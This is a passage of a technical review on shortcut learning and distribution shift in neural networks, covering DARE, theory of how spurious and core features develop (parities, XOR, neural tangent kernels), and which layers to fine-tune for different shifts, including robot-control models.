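where β_kept is the part of β that DARE retains, β_dropped is the part it discards, and B limits how far a wrong guess at the covariance can mix the two. When B = 0, this equals the worst-case error of a head that ignores its input and always outputs zero. The proof acknowledges the tie and notes that DARE's error never quite reaches the bound. When B is above zero, the formula gives DARE a higher worst case than the constant head, so the claim of optimality seems to need B = 0. The theorem gives a reason to drop the directions that vary between domains, but little assurance about accuracy.

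If the domain means vary in r directions, DARE finds the best weights after training on r domains whose means differ in independent ways. With fewer domains, its extra error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of domains, provided most of the variation lies in a few directions. Earlier theory had shown only a threshold number of domains. Three of the four benchmarks have only three training domains each, which is few for a representation with 2,048 entries.

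DARE's model does not cover the broken shortcut from the start of the section, where the best achievable error rose from 0.2 to 1 when x₂ stopped depending on y. In DARE's model, the representation determines ε and y depends on ε in the same way in every domain, so the best achievable error cannot change like that. DARE can correct for features that a new domain stretches or shifts, but not for one that used to carry information about the label and no longer does.

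### Results on the benchmarks

Rosenfeld and colleagues gave every method the same frozen features and compared only the heads. The table averages their results over the unseen domains of each benchmark. Reweighted ERM adjusts for the size of each training domain. For the last column, Ye and colleagues trained separate networks with ERM and then refit the head on the unseen domain, so it shows only roughly how much room for improvement there was.

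| Benchmark | ERM | Reweighted ERM | DARE | Head refitted on the unseen domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 76.6% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.4% | – |

DARE gained up to three points over ERM. Its gain was perhaps a third of what refitting the head could recover on Office-Home, and a smaller share on the other datasets. On DomainNet, reweighting alone came within half a point of DARE.

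Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate head to each domain in VLCS and measured how similar the heads were, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. DARE's adjustment raised the similarity from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72, by far the largest improvement on the three benchmarks they measured, but DARE was no more accurate than ERM on VLCS. Aligning the domains' best heads evidently isn't enough when the remaining errors have another cause.

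DARE can also use unlabeled images from the new domain to estimate that domain's covariance directly, without retraining. The error bound for this version requires on the order of the number of features squared in images, about four million for a ResNet-50. In the paper's experiments, this version did not beat methods designed to use such images.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced in the 2019 paper, seeks features for which one head is optimal in every training domain. Earlier work had found that IRM and group DRO did 5 to 10 points worse than ERM on some DomainNet domains when they trained every layer. When they trained only the head on frozen features, both did at least slightly better than ERM on average across DomainNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that these methods either learn worse features or are hard to optimize in a deep network, and that any benefit they bring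 comes from the last layer.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that IRM learns worse features than ERM. When they fitted a new head on the unseen domain, IRM's features scored 72.4% on PACS and 48.3% on Office-Home, against 91.7% and 76.6% for ERM's. Group DRO's features scored slightly higher than ERM's, by 1.3 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home.

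## How core and spurious features develop during training

The linear models of the previous section receive the core feature as a ready-made input. A network that classifies photographs has to compute it, and the shortcut may already be lowering the loss while it does so. XOR is the simplest core feature that no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be +1 when they differ and −1 when they match, so y = −x₁x₂. Either input alone is useless for predicting the label. A network with one hidden layer can compute it as

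y = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

which takes four hidden units, two for each absolute value. A shortcut x₃ that usually equals y needs no such construction, because the network can simply copy it.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved for a simple network that ERM learns both kinds of feature, and learns the spurious one faster when its correlation with the label is stronger. They also found that objectives designed for distribution shift rarely add new features to a network already trained with ERM, so they do little to improve a core feature that ERM learned poorly. *Complexity Matters* points out that each feature in their model is a single bit, and that noise makes one harder to learn than the other. XOR can be difficult even without noise, because it takes work to compute.

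### Features of adjustable complexity

In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel built data in which they could set that difficulty. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. One set of c entries determines the core feature, another set of s entries determines the spurious feature, and the rest are irrelevant. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature equals the label in a fraction λ of the training examples, so λ = 0.5 means no correlation and λ = 1 means perfect correlation.

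They used two families of functions, parities and staircases. A parity is the product of its entries. XOR, for example, is a parity of two entries with the sign reversed. If any entry is left out, the others give no information about the product, and the computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its length. A staircase is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, where learning each term helps with learning the next, so the computation needed grows much more slowly with length.

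Most of Qiu, Kuang and Goel's networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and were trained on new examples at every step, so they could not memorize any. To track the core feature, the researchers measured how well the network's answers matched it on data where the shortcut was uninformative. They then refitted the last layer on balanced data and measured again.

Networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The delay was small until the correlation strength, λ, reached about 0.8, and then rose steeply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Given unlimited new examples, the network eventually computed the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed set of examples, the shortcut did lasting damage to the core feature. Many networks trained on parities ended with a poor core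 feature, and the outcome depended heavily on their random starting weights.

### Why a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Part of the delay comes from the first gradients. When both features are parities, the initial pull towards the shortcut's entries exceeds the pull towards the core entries by a factor of about

(2λ − 1) · n^((c−s)/2)

where n is the length of the input. With 100 entries, a core parity of four, a shortcut parity of two and λ = 0.9, the factor is 80.

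The rest comes from what happens once the network has learned the shortcut. The best it can do with the shortcut alone is to give a probability of λ to the label that the shortcut suggests, which corresponds to a score of ln(λ/(1 − λ)). Under the usual log loss, an example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. That is 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority one. Multiplying each by its share of the data gives

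λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

compared with ½ for an untrained network on data without a shortcut. The gradient towards the core feature is therefore 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be. This factor is 64% at λ = 0.8, 36% at 0.9, 19% at 0.95, 4% at 0.99 and zero at 1. It falls slowly at first and then quickly, much like the measured delay. The derivation assumes that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible while the remainder still outputs almost nothing.

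### Why the shortcut stays, and what a new last layer changes

The shortcut usually remains after the network has learned the core feature. When λ was about 0.6, the shortcut became less decodable as the core feature developed. At high λ, it stayed decodable through long training, even with a penalty on large weights.

A small calculation explains why. Suppose the core part of the network contributes a score of γ_c towards the correct label and the shortcut part contributes γ_s towards the label it suggests. The average loss is then

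−λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s), where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The table gives the γ_s that minimizes this loss at λ = 0.95.

| Core score γ_c | Best shortcut score γ_s | Score on minority examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94, wrong |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17, wrong |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 2.49 |

The shortcut still lowers the loss no matter how strong the core feature becomes. Qiu, Kuang and Goel write that the best γ_s tends to zero as γ_c grows without bound, but minimizing their formula gives a limit of ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)), about 1.47 here. A network can therefore classify every minority example correctly and still rely on the shortcut.

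The same calculation explains the effect of last-layer retraining. On balanced data λ is 0.5 and the best γ_s is zero, so minority examples are classified correctly whenever γ_c is above zero. Retraining corrects every minority answer in the second row of the table and changes none in the last row. In the Boolean networks, retraining did help most early in training.

A new last layer can do this only if it can reduce the shortcut's influence separately from the core feature's. This was possible in the Boolean networks because the hidden units had divided into two groups. Units that picked up the shortcut early kept their large weights on its entries, and others later developed large weights on the core entries. In the parity network, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 on core units and 0.97 on spurious ones. Refitting the last layer on balanced data changed these to 0.57 and 0.01. Refitting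 it on data with the original correlation gave 0.57 and 0.16, which also favors the core feature but leaves more of the shortcut.

Evidence for such a division in image networks is weaker. Qiu, Kuang and Goel refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and counted the entries with sizable weights.

| Dataset | Entries for the core feature | Entries for the shortcut | Shared | Shared if chosen at random |
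| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

They take the small overlap as a sign of two separate subnetworks. But two random selections of the same sizes from 2,048 entries would share about as many entries (calculated in the last column), so the overlap is small mainly because each selection is small. Deleting the shared entries barely changed how well either feature could be decoded, which does show that neither depends on them.

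### When the two features develop together

When the features are parities, the network goes through an early period in which it follows the shortcut and has learned almost nothing about the core feature. Just Train Twice and similar methods, which upweight an early network's mistakes, depend on such a period. With staircase features, the network learned the easy steps of both features at the same time, and its early mistakes were a poor guide to which examples belonged to minority groups.

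Qiu, Kuang and Goel built a harder version of the Dominoes image dataset, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the shortcut. Throughout training, the examples picked out by Just Train Twice and a similar method matched the true minority examples poorly. The number of examples in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, stayed below 0.5.

Last-layer retraining also recovered less on these data. On the harder Dominoes, a network trained with the shortcut at λ = 0.95 had a balanced accuracy of about 69%, which rose to 78% with a new last layer. A network trained without the correlation reached 85%. On a hard staircase with 60,000 examples and λ = 0.9, the corresponding accuracies were 78%, 81% and 88%. (These accuracies are converted from the correlations the paper reports.) Retraining therefore failed to recover about half of the shortfall on Dominoes and two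 thirds on the staircase. Benchmarks in which the shortcut is far simpler than the core feature may overstate how much retraining recovers elsewhere.

### A proof for XOR

The theory in *Complexity Matters* describes separate moments of training and assumes what the network has learned by each. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the whole process for one case. The inputs have d entries of ±1, the label is y = −x₁x₂, and x₃ is the shortcut. The minority examples, in which x₃ has the wrong sign, make up a share q of the data, so q = 1 − λ. The network averages the outputs of p hidden units,

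f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x)

and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once from small random weights, with a new batch of examples at each step.

In the first phase the outputs are close to zero, so every example has about the same influence on the weights. Each unit's weight on x₃ soon takes the same sign as its output weight a, and from then on the two reinforce each other. Up to constant factors, the weight grows at each step by

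η(|w₃| + θ)

where η is the learning rate and θ is the length of the unit's weight vector at the start. The weights that compute XOR can also grow in proportion to their size, but their constant term is smaller by a factor of about √d. A unit gains weight on x₁ only to the extent that it already has some on x₂, and with d inputs each starting weight is tiny. After roughly (log log d)/η steps, the network answers with the sign of x₃ on almost every input.

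The second phase takes up most of the training. The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct label. By this phase, it is about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority ones, where γ is half the average of w₃² over the units. The factor of one half is there because only about half of the units respond to any one input. An example influences the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^margin), so at γ = 4 a majority example has 1.8% of the maximum influence and a minority example has 98%.

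This is why a large majority-group margin stalls XOR. Most examples are in the majority group, and they would teach the network XOR as well as the minority examples would, but their influence shrinks roughly as e^(−γ). The minority examples keep their influence but are too few to make up for it. The weight on x₃, meanwhile, changes by about

η w₃ (1 − q − φ(γ))

with φ as before. It keeps growing, ever more slowly, until γ reaches ln((1 − q)/q). That is the same limit as ln(λ/(1 − λ)), the best score for a network that has only the shortcut.

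LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers what they call a maximally strong correlation, in which q shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. In that case, γ stays below its limit throughout the training they analyze, so the shortcut keeps growing. Their analysis ends after about (log d)/η steps, when a network without a shortcut would have learned XOR. By then, with high probability, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority group and close to zero on the minority group.

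The theorem does not rule out that the network learns XOR later. It also concerns the network's own answers, while the success of DFR depends on what a refitted last layer could extract. The proof shows that the XOR weights have grown only by a factor polylogarithmic in d, so the hidden layer has barely begun to form the feature. A refitted last layer would have to find XOR among nearly random units, which might be possible only if there were very many of them.

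### When the minority share does not vanish

With a constant share of minority examples, γ can overshoot its limit, after which the weight on x₃ shrinks and the majority examples regain some influence. In simulations with 100 inputs, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that several hidden units learned XOR at around step 500 when q was large enough. Those units had little weight on the shortcut, while others kept substantial weight on it. This matches the 2024 experiments, in which the network had separate subnetworks and the shortcut persisted.

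They have no full proof for this case, only a calculation for a single idealized unit. Suppose the shortcut has settled at its limit γ* = ln((1 − q)/q) and the XOR weight starts at a small value w₀. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at rate R and overtakes the shortcut at time τ*:

R = 2q(1 − q)γ*, τ* = ln(√γ* / w₀) / R

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table uses w₀ = 0.01.

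| Minority share q | Shortcut limit γ* | Growth rate of XOR | Time until XOR overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | about 400 |

The same factor, 2q(1 − q), slowed learning of the core feature in *Complexity Matters*. Cutting the minority share from 10% to 5% adds little to the time the unit takes to learn the feature, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% makes that time nearly seven times as long. With no minority examples, the unit never learns it. How much of the core feature a network has learned therefore depends on the length of training as well as on the correlation.

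### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Two other papers from 2026 use the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output f with respect to its weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on an input x′ changes the network's output at x. In an extremely wide network, this kernel barely changes during training. With squared loss, the training error then splits into independent parts, one along each eigenvector of the kernel. The part along eigenvector i shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, λᵢ is the eigenvalue, and t is the training time, so the network fits the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues first.

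Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network on data that form round clusters. If cluster k holds a share π_k of the examples, has mean μ_k, and its mean is at right angles to the others, its direction has the eigenvalue

V + π_k‖μ_k‖²

where V is the average variance within clusters. Large clusters therefore come first. After training has converged, the weight on that direction has size

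π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

In an example with cluster means of length 1, two majority clusters each contain 47.5% of the examples and two minority clusters each contain 2.5%. With V = 0.01, the network learns the majority directions 14 times as fast as the minority directions, but the final weights are 0.98 for the majority and 0.71 for the minority. With V = 0.5, it learns the majority directions less than twice as fast, but the final weights are 0.49 and 0.05. Longer training therefore largely corrects the imbalance when the clusters are tight, but hardly corrects it when they are spread out.

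The "features" in this model are clusters of examples, and bird and background don't quite fit that description. In the two-feature classifier from the start of the report, with the background right 95% of the time, the leading direction is the sum of the bird and background entries, with an eigenvalue of 1.9 (plus V), while their difference has an eigenvalue of 0.1. The network would first learn a mixture of the two and separate them only much later. The leading direction leans towards the background only if the background entry is larger. If that entry is twice as large, the background gets about twice the weight of the bird.

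Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels a shortcut would give aligned better with the leading eigenvectors than the true labels did. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand to match the network's predictions on test images, which weakens this evidence.

One proposed explanation for shortcuts is that training tends to widen margins. A penalty on large outputs removes that tendency, but when the penalty is very strong, a linear network ends up with the same decision boundary as under squared loss, and that boundary still favors the larger clusters.

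Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured the order of learning more directly. While training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they recorded its average class scores for landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background scores converged much faster than the bird scores. Their theorem says the shortcut starts faster exactly when

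β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features in the kernel. At λ = 0.95 the shortcut needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and at λ = 0.6 five times. The theorem assumes that separate sets of weights handle the two features, the division that the 2024 experiments observed in small networks and could not establish in image networks. It also holds only for some unspecified time at the beginning.

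If the kernel stays fixed during training, the hidden layers hardly change. Fixed-kernel analyses therefore describe how quickly a network uses features that are available from the start. They cannot show whether training creates a core feature that the starting weights lacked.

### Agreement with the experiments, and what the theorems leave out

In both theory and the Dominoes experiments, core features are hardest to learn when the spurious correlation is perfect. In theory, if there are no minority examples, the gradient towards the core feature vanishes once the network is confident in the shortcut. In Dominoes, the car-or-truck feature was usable at 99% correlation but missing at 100%. On ColorMNIST, a new last layer recovered less of the core feature as the correlation rose. This gradual decline is also consistent with the core feature developing more slowly within a fixed training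 time.

Shah and colleagues' slab data do not seem to fit, since their networks ignored a perfect feature in favor of a shortcut that was right only 95% of the time. Memorization may explain the difference. Those networks had fitted nearly all the training examples that the shortcut got wrong, and memorized examples have almost no further influence on the weights. In the XOR theorem and the main Boolean experiments, every batch is new, so the minority examples never lose their influence through memorization.

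Training on a fixed dataset, where networks can memorize, is the most important case the XOR theorem doesn't cover. LaBonte and Muthukumar list other cases it leaves out: networks with more than one hidden layer, batches of a single example, inputs with values other than ±1, and several core features and shortcuts competing at once. Their full proof also requires the minority groups' share of the data to shrink toward zero, whereas that share is fixed at about 5% in benchmarks such as Waterbirds. For core features more complex than XOR, the 2024 analysis covers only parts of training.

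The theorems also assume plain gradient descent, while most language models train with other optimizers. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared three other optimizers on parities of up to 20 factors, with no shortcut in the data. At ten factors, SGD with momentum reached 84.8% accuracy, Adam 78.1% and Muon, a newer method, 75.0%. From 13 factors on, all three were close to guessing, although the best possible accuracy was still above 90%. Networks can therefore fail to learn a core feature even when there is no shortcut.

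Finally, the theorems assume random starting weights or a kernel that stays fixed during training. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that the strength and complexity of the shortcut in Dominoes had little effect on how ResNets pretrained on ImageNet learned the dataset, but did affect networks trained from random weights. Pretrained networks may already have much of the core feature before they see the biased data, so the competition between features that these proofs describe may be largely over by then.

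## Which layers must change for which kind of distribution shift

A pretrained network that already has the core feature may need only a new last layer when a shortcut stops working. Other changes in the data, such as blurred photographs, may require changes to other layers. Several groups have compared which layers need retraining under different kinds of distribution shift, and their results provide another kind of evidence about which part of a network is failing.

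### Tuning one block and freezing the rest

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned them on a small labeled set from a different target distribution. In each run they updated only one block of neighboring layers, a method they call surgical fine-tuning. Last-layer retraining is the special case in which that block is the head.

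They sort distribution shifts by what changes:

- In an input-level shift, the images look different but show the same objects. CIFAR-10-C, for example, contains CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur or frost.
- In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but contain different subtypes. In Entity-30, the class "vegetables" covers some kinds of vegetable in the source data and other kinds in the target data.
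- In an output-level shift, the features stay the same but their relation to the label changes. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the bird in the source images but not in the target images.

Lee and colleagues tuned one block of a ResNet at a time and picked the block that did best on held-out target images. An early block worked best for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for output-level shifts.

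| Target data | Kind of shift | No tuning | All layers tuned | Best single block tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | input | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted ImageNet) | input | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 (new animal subtypes) | feature | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | feature | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip (label y becomes 9 − y) | output | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
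| Waterbirds | output | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | output | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies. Their target sets contain equal numbers of images from all four groups, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would still get half the images right.

Tuning only the best block beat tuning the whole network on every dataset, but often by little. The gain on Living-17 was 0.4 points, less than the standard error, and the gain on Waterbirds was 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.2 for each method. The results for Waterbirds and CelebA agree with those of DFR.

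The choice of block mattered more in a vision transformer that Lee and colleagues tuned on Living-17. Tuning only the third of its four blocks gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for tuning all layers and 72.6% for tuning only the last layer. The representation that reached the head evidently did not work well for the new animal subtypes, at least with the 850 images available for tuning.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which separate steps generate the data and a shift usually alters only one of them. Blur enters at the end of this process. A classifier works backwards from the image to the label, so it should be able to correct for blur in its first layers.

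### Hospital images and satellite photographs

Lee and colleagues also tested two naturally occurring shifts. Camelyon17 contains medical images from five hospitals, whose equipment and lighting differ. FMOW contains satellite images, and the target was the African part of its test set. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 100 images from Camelyon17 and 62 from FMOW, and later repeated the experiment with the optimizer AdamW instead of SGD.

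| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMOW, SGD | FMOW, AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% |
| Embedding layer (the first) | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% |

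With SGD, tuning the embedding layer worked best on Camelyon17, and tuning the last three blocks worked best on FMOW. Lee and colleagues see this as consistent with their categories, since the lighting differences in Camelyon17 resemble an input-level shift and the differences in the shape and spacing of buildings in FMOW resemble a feature-level shift.

The AdamW results weaken Camelyon17 as evidence that the choice of layer matters. A network trained with AdamW on the source hospitals scored 96.2% on the new hospital before any tuning on target data, more than the best SGD network scored after tuning. The choice of layer to tune then made a difference of less than two points. Most of the original failure therefore came from the source training, and a better optimizer removed it.

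The pattern on FMOW held with AdamW, although tuning all the layers was unstable and left the network worse than before. In a larger vision transformer, tuning all the layers gave 52.9% and tuning only the last three blocks gave 52.4%, so tuning the later blocks was no longer better.

### Why one layer can fit a shift that the other cannot

Lee and colleagues prove the basic point for a network with two layers,

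f(x) = v · max(0, Bx)

where the matrix B holds the first layer's weights and the vector v the last layer's. Suppose that the network fits the source data perfectly.

In an input shift, the network receives Ax instead of x while the labels stay the same. If A is invertible, as it is for changes in brightness and some kinds of blur, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the network's original outputs, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining only the last layer, v, may not help. For example, if A reverses the sign of every input and all entries of Bx were positive in the source data, every hidden unit outputs max(0, negative number) = 0, so no choice of v can recover the label.

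Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a constant t. Replacing v with tv corrects the network's outputs. Changing B alone may not work, because if t = −1 and all the weights in v are positive, the output can never be negative.

A shortcut that stops working differs from both of these cases. In Waterbirds, the label still depends on the bird in the same way, and only the proportions of the four groups change. When labels are rescaled, a new last layer provably works in any network that fitted the source data. There is no such guarantee for a shortcut, and in the earlier linear example with a single hidden unit, a new last layer was almost useless. Retraining the last layer works best on Waterbirds and CelebA, but that is a finding about those networks and doesn't follow from calling the shift "output-level".

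### Why tuning everything can make a network forget

Even when tuning one layer is enough, tuning the others as well can do damage if target examples are scarce. Lee and colleagues prove this for a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v(b · x).

For example, suppose the correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ and x₃ was always zero in the source data. The network has learned v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). The target set has only two examples, (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 0, 1) with label 3, so x₂ is zero in both.

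If only b can change, it becomes (1, 1, 3), and the network is right everywhere. If v can change too, both layers move to fit the new example. When training takes very small steps, v² − ‖b‖² stays constant, a property that Ye and colleagues also used, and b₂ cannot change because x₂ is zero in both examples. Training ends near v = 1.78 and b = (0.56, 1, 1.69). The network now fits both examples, but its weight on x₂, v × b₂, has risen from the correct value of 1 to 1.78 because v grew and b₂ could not shrink to compensate. One target example with a nonzero x₂ would have corrected the error.

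The theorem covers a target set in which half of the examples come from the source distribution and half from new directions. If there are enough examples to cover the new directions but fewer examples than source directions, tuning only the first layer reaches zero error with high probability, while tuning both layers leaves some error throughout training. The theorem does not specify how large that error is. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning only the first block helped even with a single image per class, and its advantage over full tuning shrank as more images were added.

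Parts of this proof come from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They gave pretrained networks a new head for a new task, tuned them, and tested them on data unlike the tuning data. The new head starts out wrong, and the lower layers adjust to it while it is still changing. This can distort features that worked on a wide range of images.

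Kumar and colleagues compared three procedures on ten test sets with a distribution shift. Tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 59.3%, and fitting only a new head gave 66.2%. Fitting the head first and then tuning the whole network did best, at 68.9%, presumably because the lower layers change less when the head already fits the data. Full tuning beat the new head only on the two test sets that closely resembled the training data. The general claim that fitting only a new head works better than full tuning under distribution shift applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. The talk summary *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* extends the explanation to other small parts of a network, such as the embedding layer.

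The 66.2% result also means that the pretrained features supported better predictions under shift than the fully tuned network made. A poor result after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the network never learned the useful features. Ye and colleagues found similar damage when they trained on mislabeled bird images.

### Adapting to corrupted images without labels

Lee and colleagues then repeated the comparison without target labels, using an existing method called MEMO. For each test image, MEMO makes several distorted copies, averages the network's predictions for them, and adjusts the weights to make the averaged prediction more confident. The researcher can reset the weights after every image or let the changes accumulate.

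| Layers adapted | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, accumulating | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, accumulating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | – | 46.5% | – |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

On ImageNet-C, adapting every layer improved accuracy slightly when the weights were reset after each image, but accuracy fell to 1.8% when the updates accumulated. When only the first block could change, accumulated updates raised accuracy to 49.0%. The collapse may partly reflect the settings, which Lee and colleagues took from the original MEMO work without tuning them on ImageNet-C. That work reset the weights after each image, so smaller steps might have prevented the collapse.

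Changing the first layer alone was enough on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet, but did not help on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) later reported a similar result in *ZOTTA*, where they adapted another vision transformer to ImageNet-C by changing only the parameters that rescale activations inside each layer. They updated three neighboring layers at a time. Updating layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0) worked better than updating every layer, while updating layers 6 to 8 worked worse. Changing the first layer clearly lowered accuracy. They suggest that this layer detects simple patterns that should stay as they are.

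Their rule for choosing layers measures how differently each layer responds to clean and corrupted images. They pass 64 clean and 64 corrupted images through the network, divide each layer's activations into two clusters, and score how well the clusters separate the clean images from the corrupted ones. A score near 0.5 means the layer mixes them, and the rule updates layers that score at least 0.6. The earliest layers also score high, so the rule alone does not explain why the first layer should stay frozen.

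Zhang and colleagues estimate the direction of each update from random changes to the weights, without computing gradients, and noise in those estimates could make the first layer look more fragile than it is. Their comparison with a gradient-based method supports the broader pattern, since that method reached 66.5% on ImageNet-C when it updated the rescaling parameters throughout the network and 59.4% when it updated only those in the last two blocks. So for corrupted images, the useful changes lie in the earlier half of these networks, though not always in the first layer.

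### Choosing the layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes as many training runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues tested a cheaper rule, which compares the size of the gradient g for each set of weights θ with the size of the weights themselves:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

At each pass through the data, the method rescales these relative gradient norms to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate of each set of weights by its rescaled norm. Weights with relatively large gradients then change quickly, and the rest hardly change.

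On CIFAR-10-C, the rule scored 81.4%, between full tuning (79.9%) and tuning only the best single block (82.8%). Its score on Entity-30, 80.6%, was also between the two. On the two shortcut datasets it matched full tuning, with 88.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA, so it missed the advantage of tuning only the head. A second rule, which froze layers whose gradients varied too much between examples, fell to 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

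Gains from retraining a chosen set of layers also need to be compared with the results of retraining other sets. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used gradients on misclassified images to pick three of a network's seven groups of layers for retraining, which corrected a net seven of 453 test errors. An earlier version of the paper had presented such gains as evidence that the rule finds the layers to repair. The new version retrained all 35 possible sets of three. The layers with the largest gradients were good choices but not the best ones, while the sets with the smallest gradients made the network worse by 13 to 20 errors. The paper concludes that claims about layer selection should be tested with this kind of exhaustive comparison. This takes little compute for a network with seven groups, but the number of sets grows quickly with depth.

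### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models receive camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Their parts have different jobs, which makes it easier to say what a change in one part means. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five such models with 93 million to 7 billion parameters. They changed simulated scenes in controlled ways, tuned each region of a model by itself, and measured how far its weights θ moved as a share of their original size:

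ρ = ‖θ_tuned − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

The region that moved most depended on the shift, and it was the same in all five models.

| Change in the scene | Region that moved most |
| --- | --- |
| Tint, contrast and noise in the images | vision encoder |
| Reworded instructions | language backbone |
| A new object to handle | vision encoder and action head |
| Clutter around a visible target | action head |

A second simulated benchmark gave the same leading region for every combination of model and shift. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the distance weights move is an imperfect measure of how much a region needs to change, because a large region may move a long way to make up for a fault elsewhere. They checked it against the success rate that each region recovered when tuned alone, and the two rankings mostly agreed (median rank correlation of 0.87).

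They then tried to predict the regions in advance from ten unlabeled observations and concentrate training there. Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small correction matrices beside them. The rank of a correction sets its size, and all layers usually get the same rank.

The hardware test used one of the five models on an xArm-7 robot arm, with 20 demonstrations for each shift. The table gives successes in 30 attempts, first in the scene used for tuning and then in a new scene without further training.

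| Shift | No tuning | All weights | LoRA, rank 32 everywhere | Targeted LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | 5, 1 | 25, 9 | 22, 16 | 27, 23 |
| New object | 5, 2 | 24, 8 | 20, 14 | 26, 21 |
| Reworded instruction | 5, 4 | 22, 11 | 18, 13 | 21, 16 |
| Grasping another part of the object | 0, 0 | 11, 2 | 9, 5 | 13, 11 |
| Mixed | 7, 3 | 24, 9 | 22, 12 | 25, 20 |
| Target object partly hidden | 4 | 19 | 17 | 16 |

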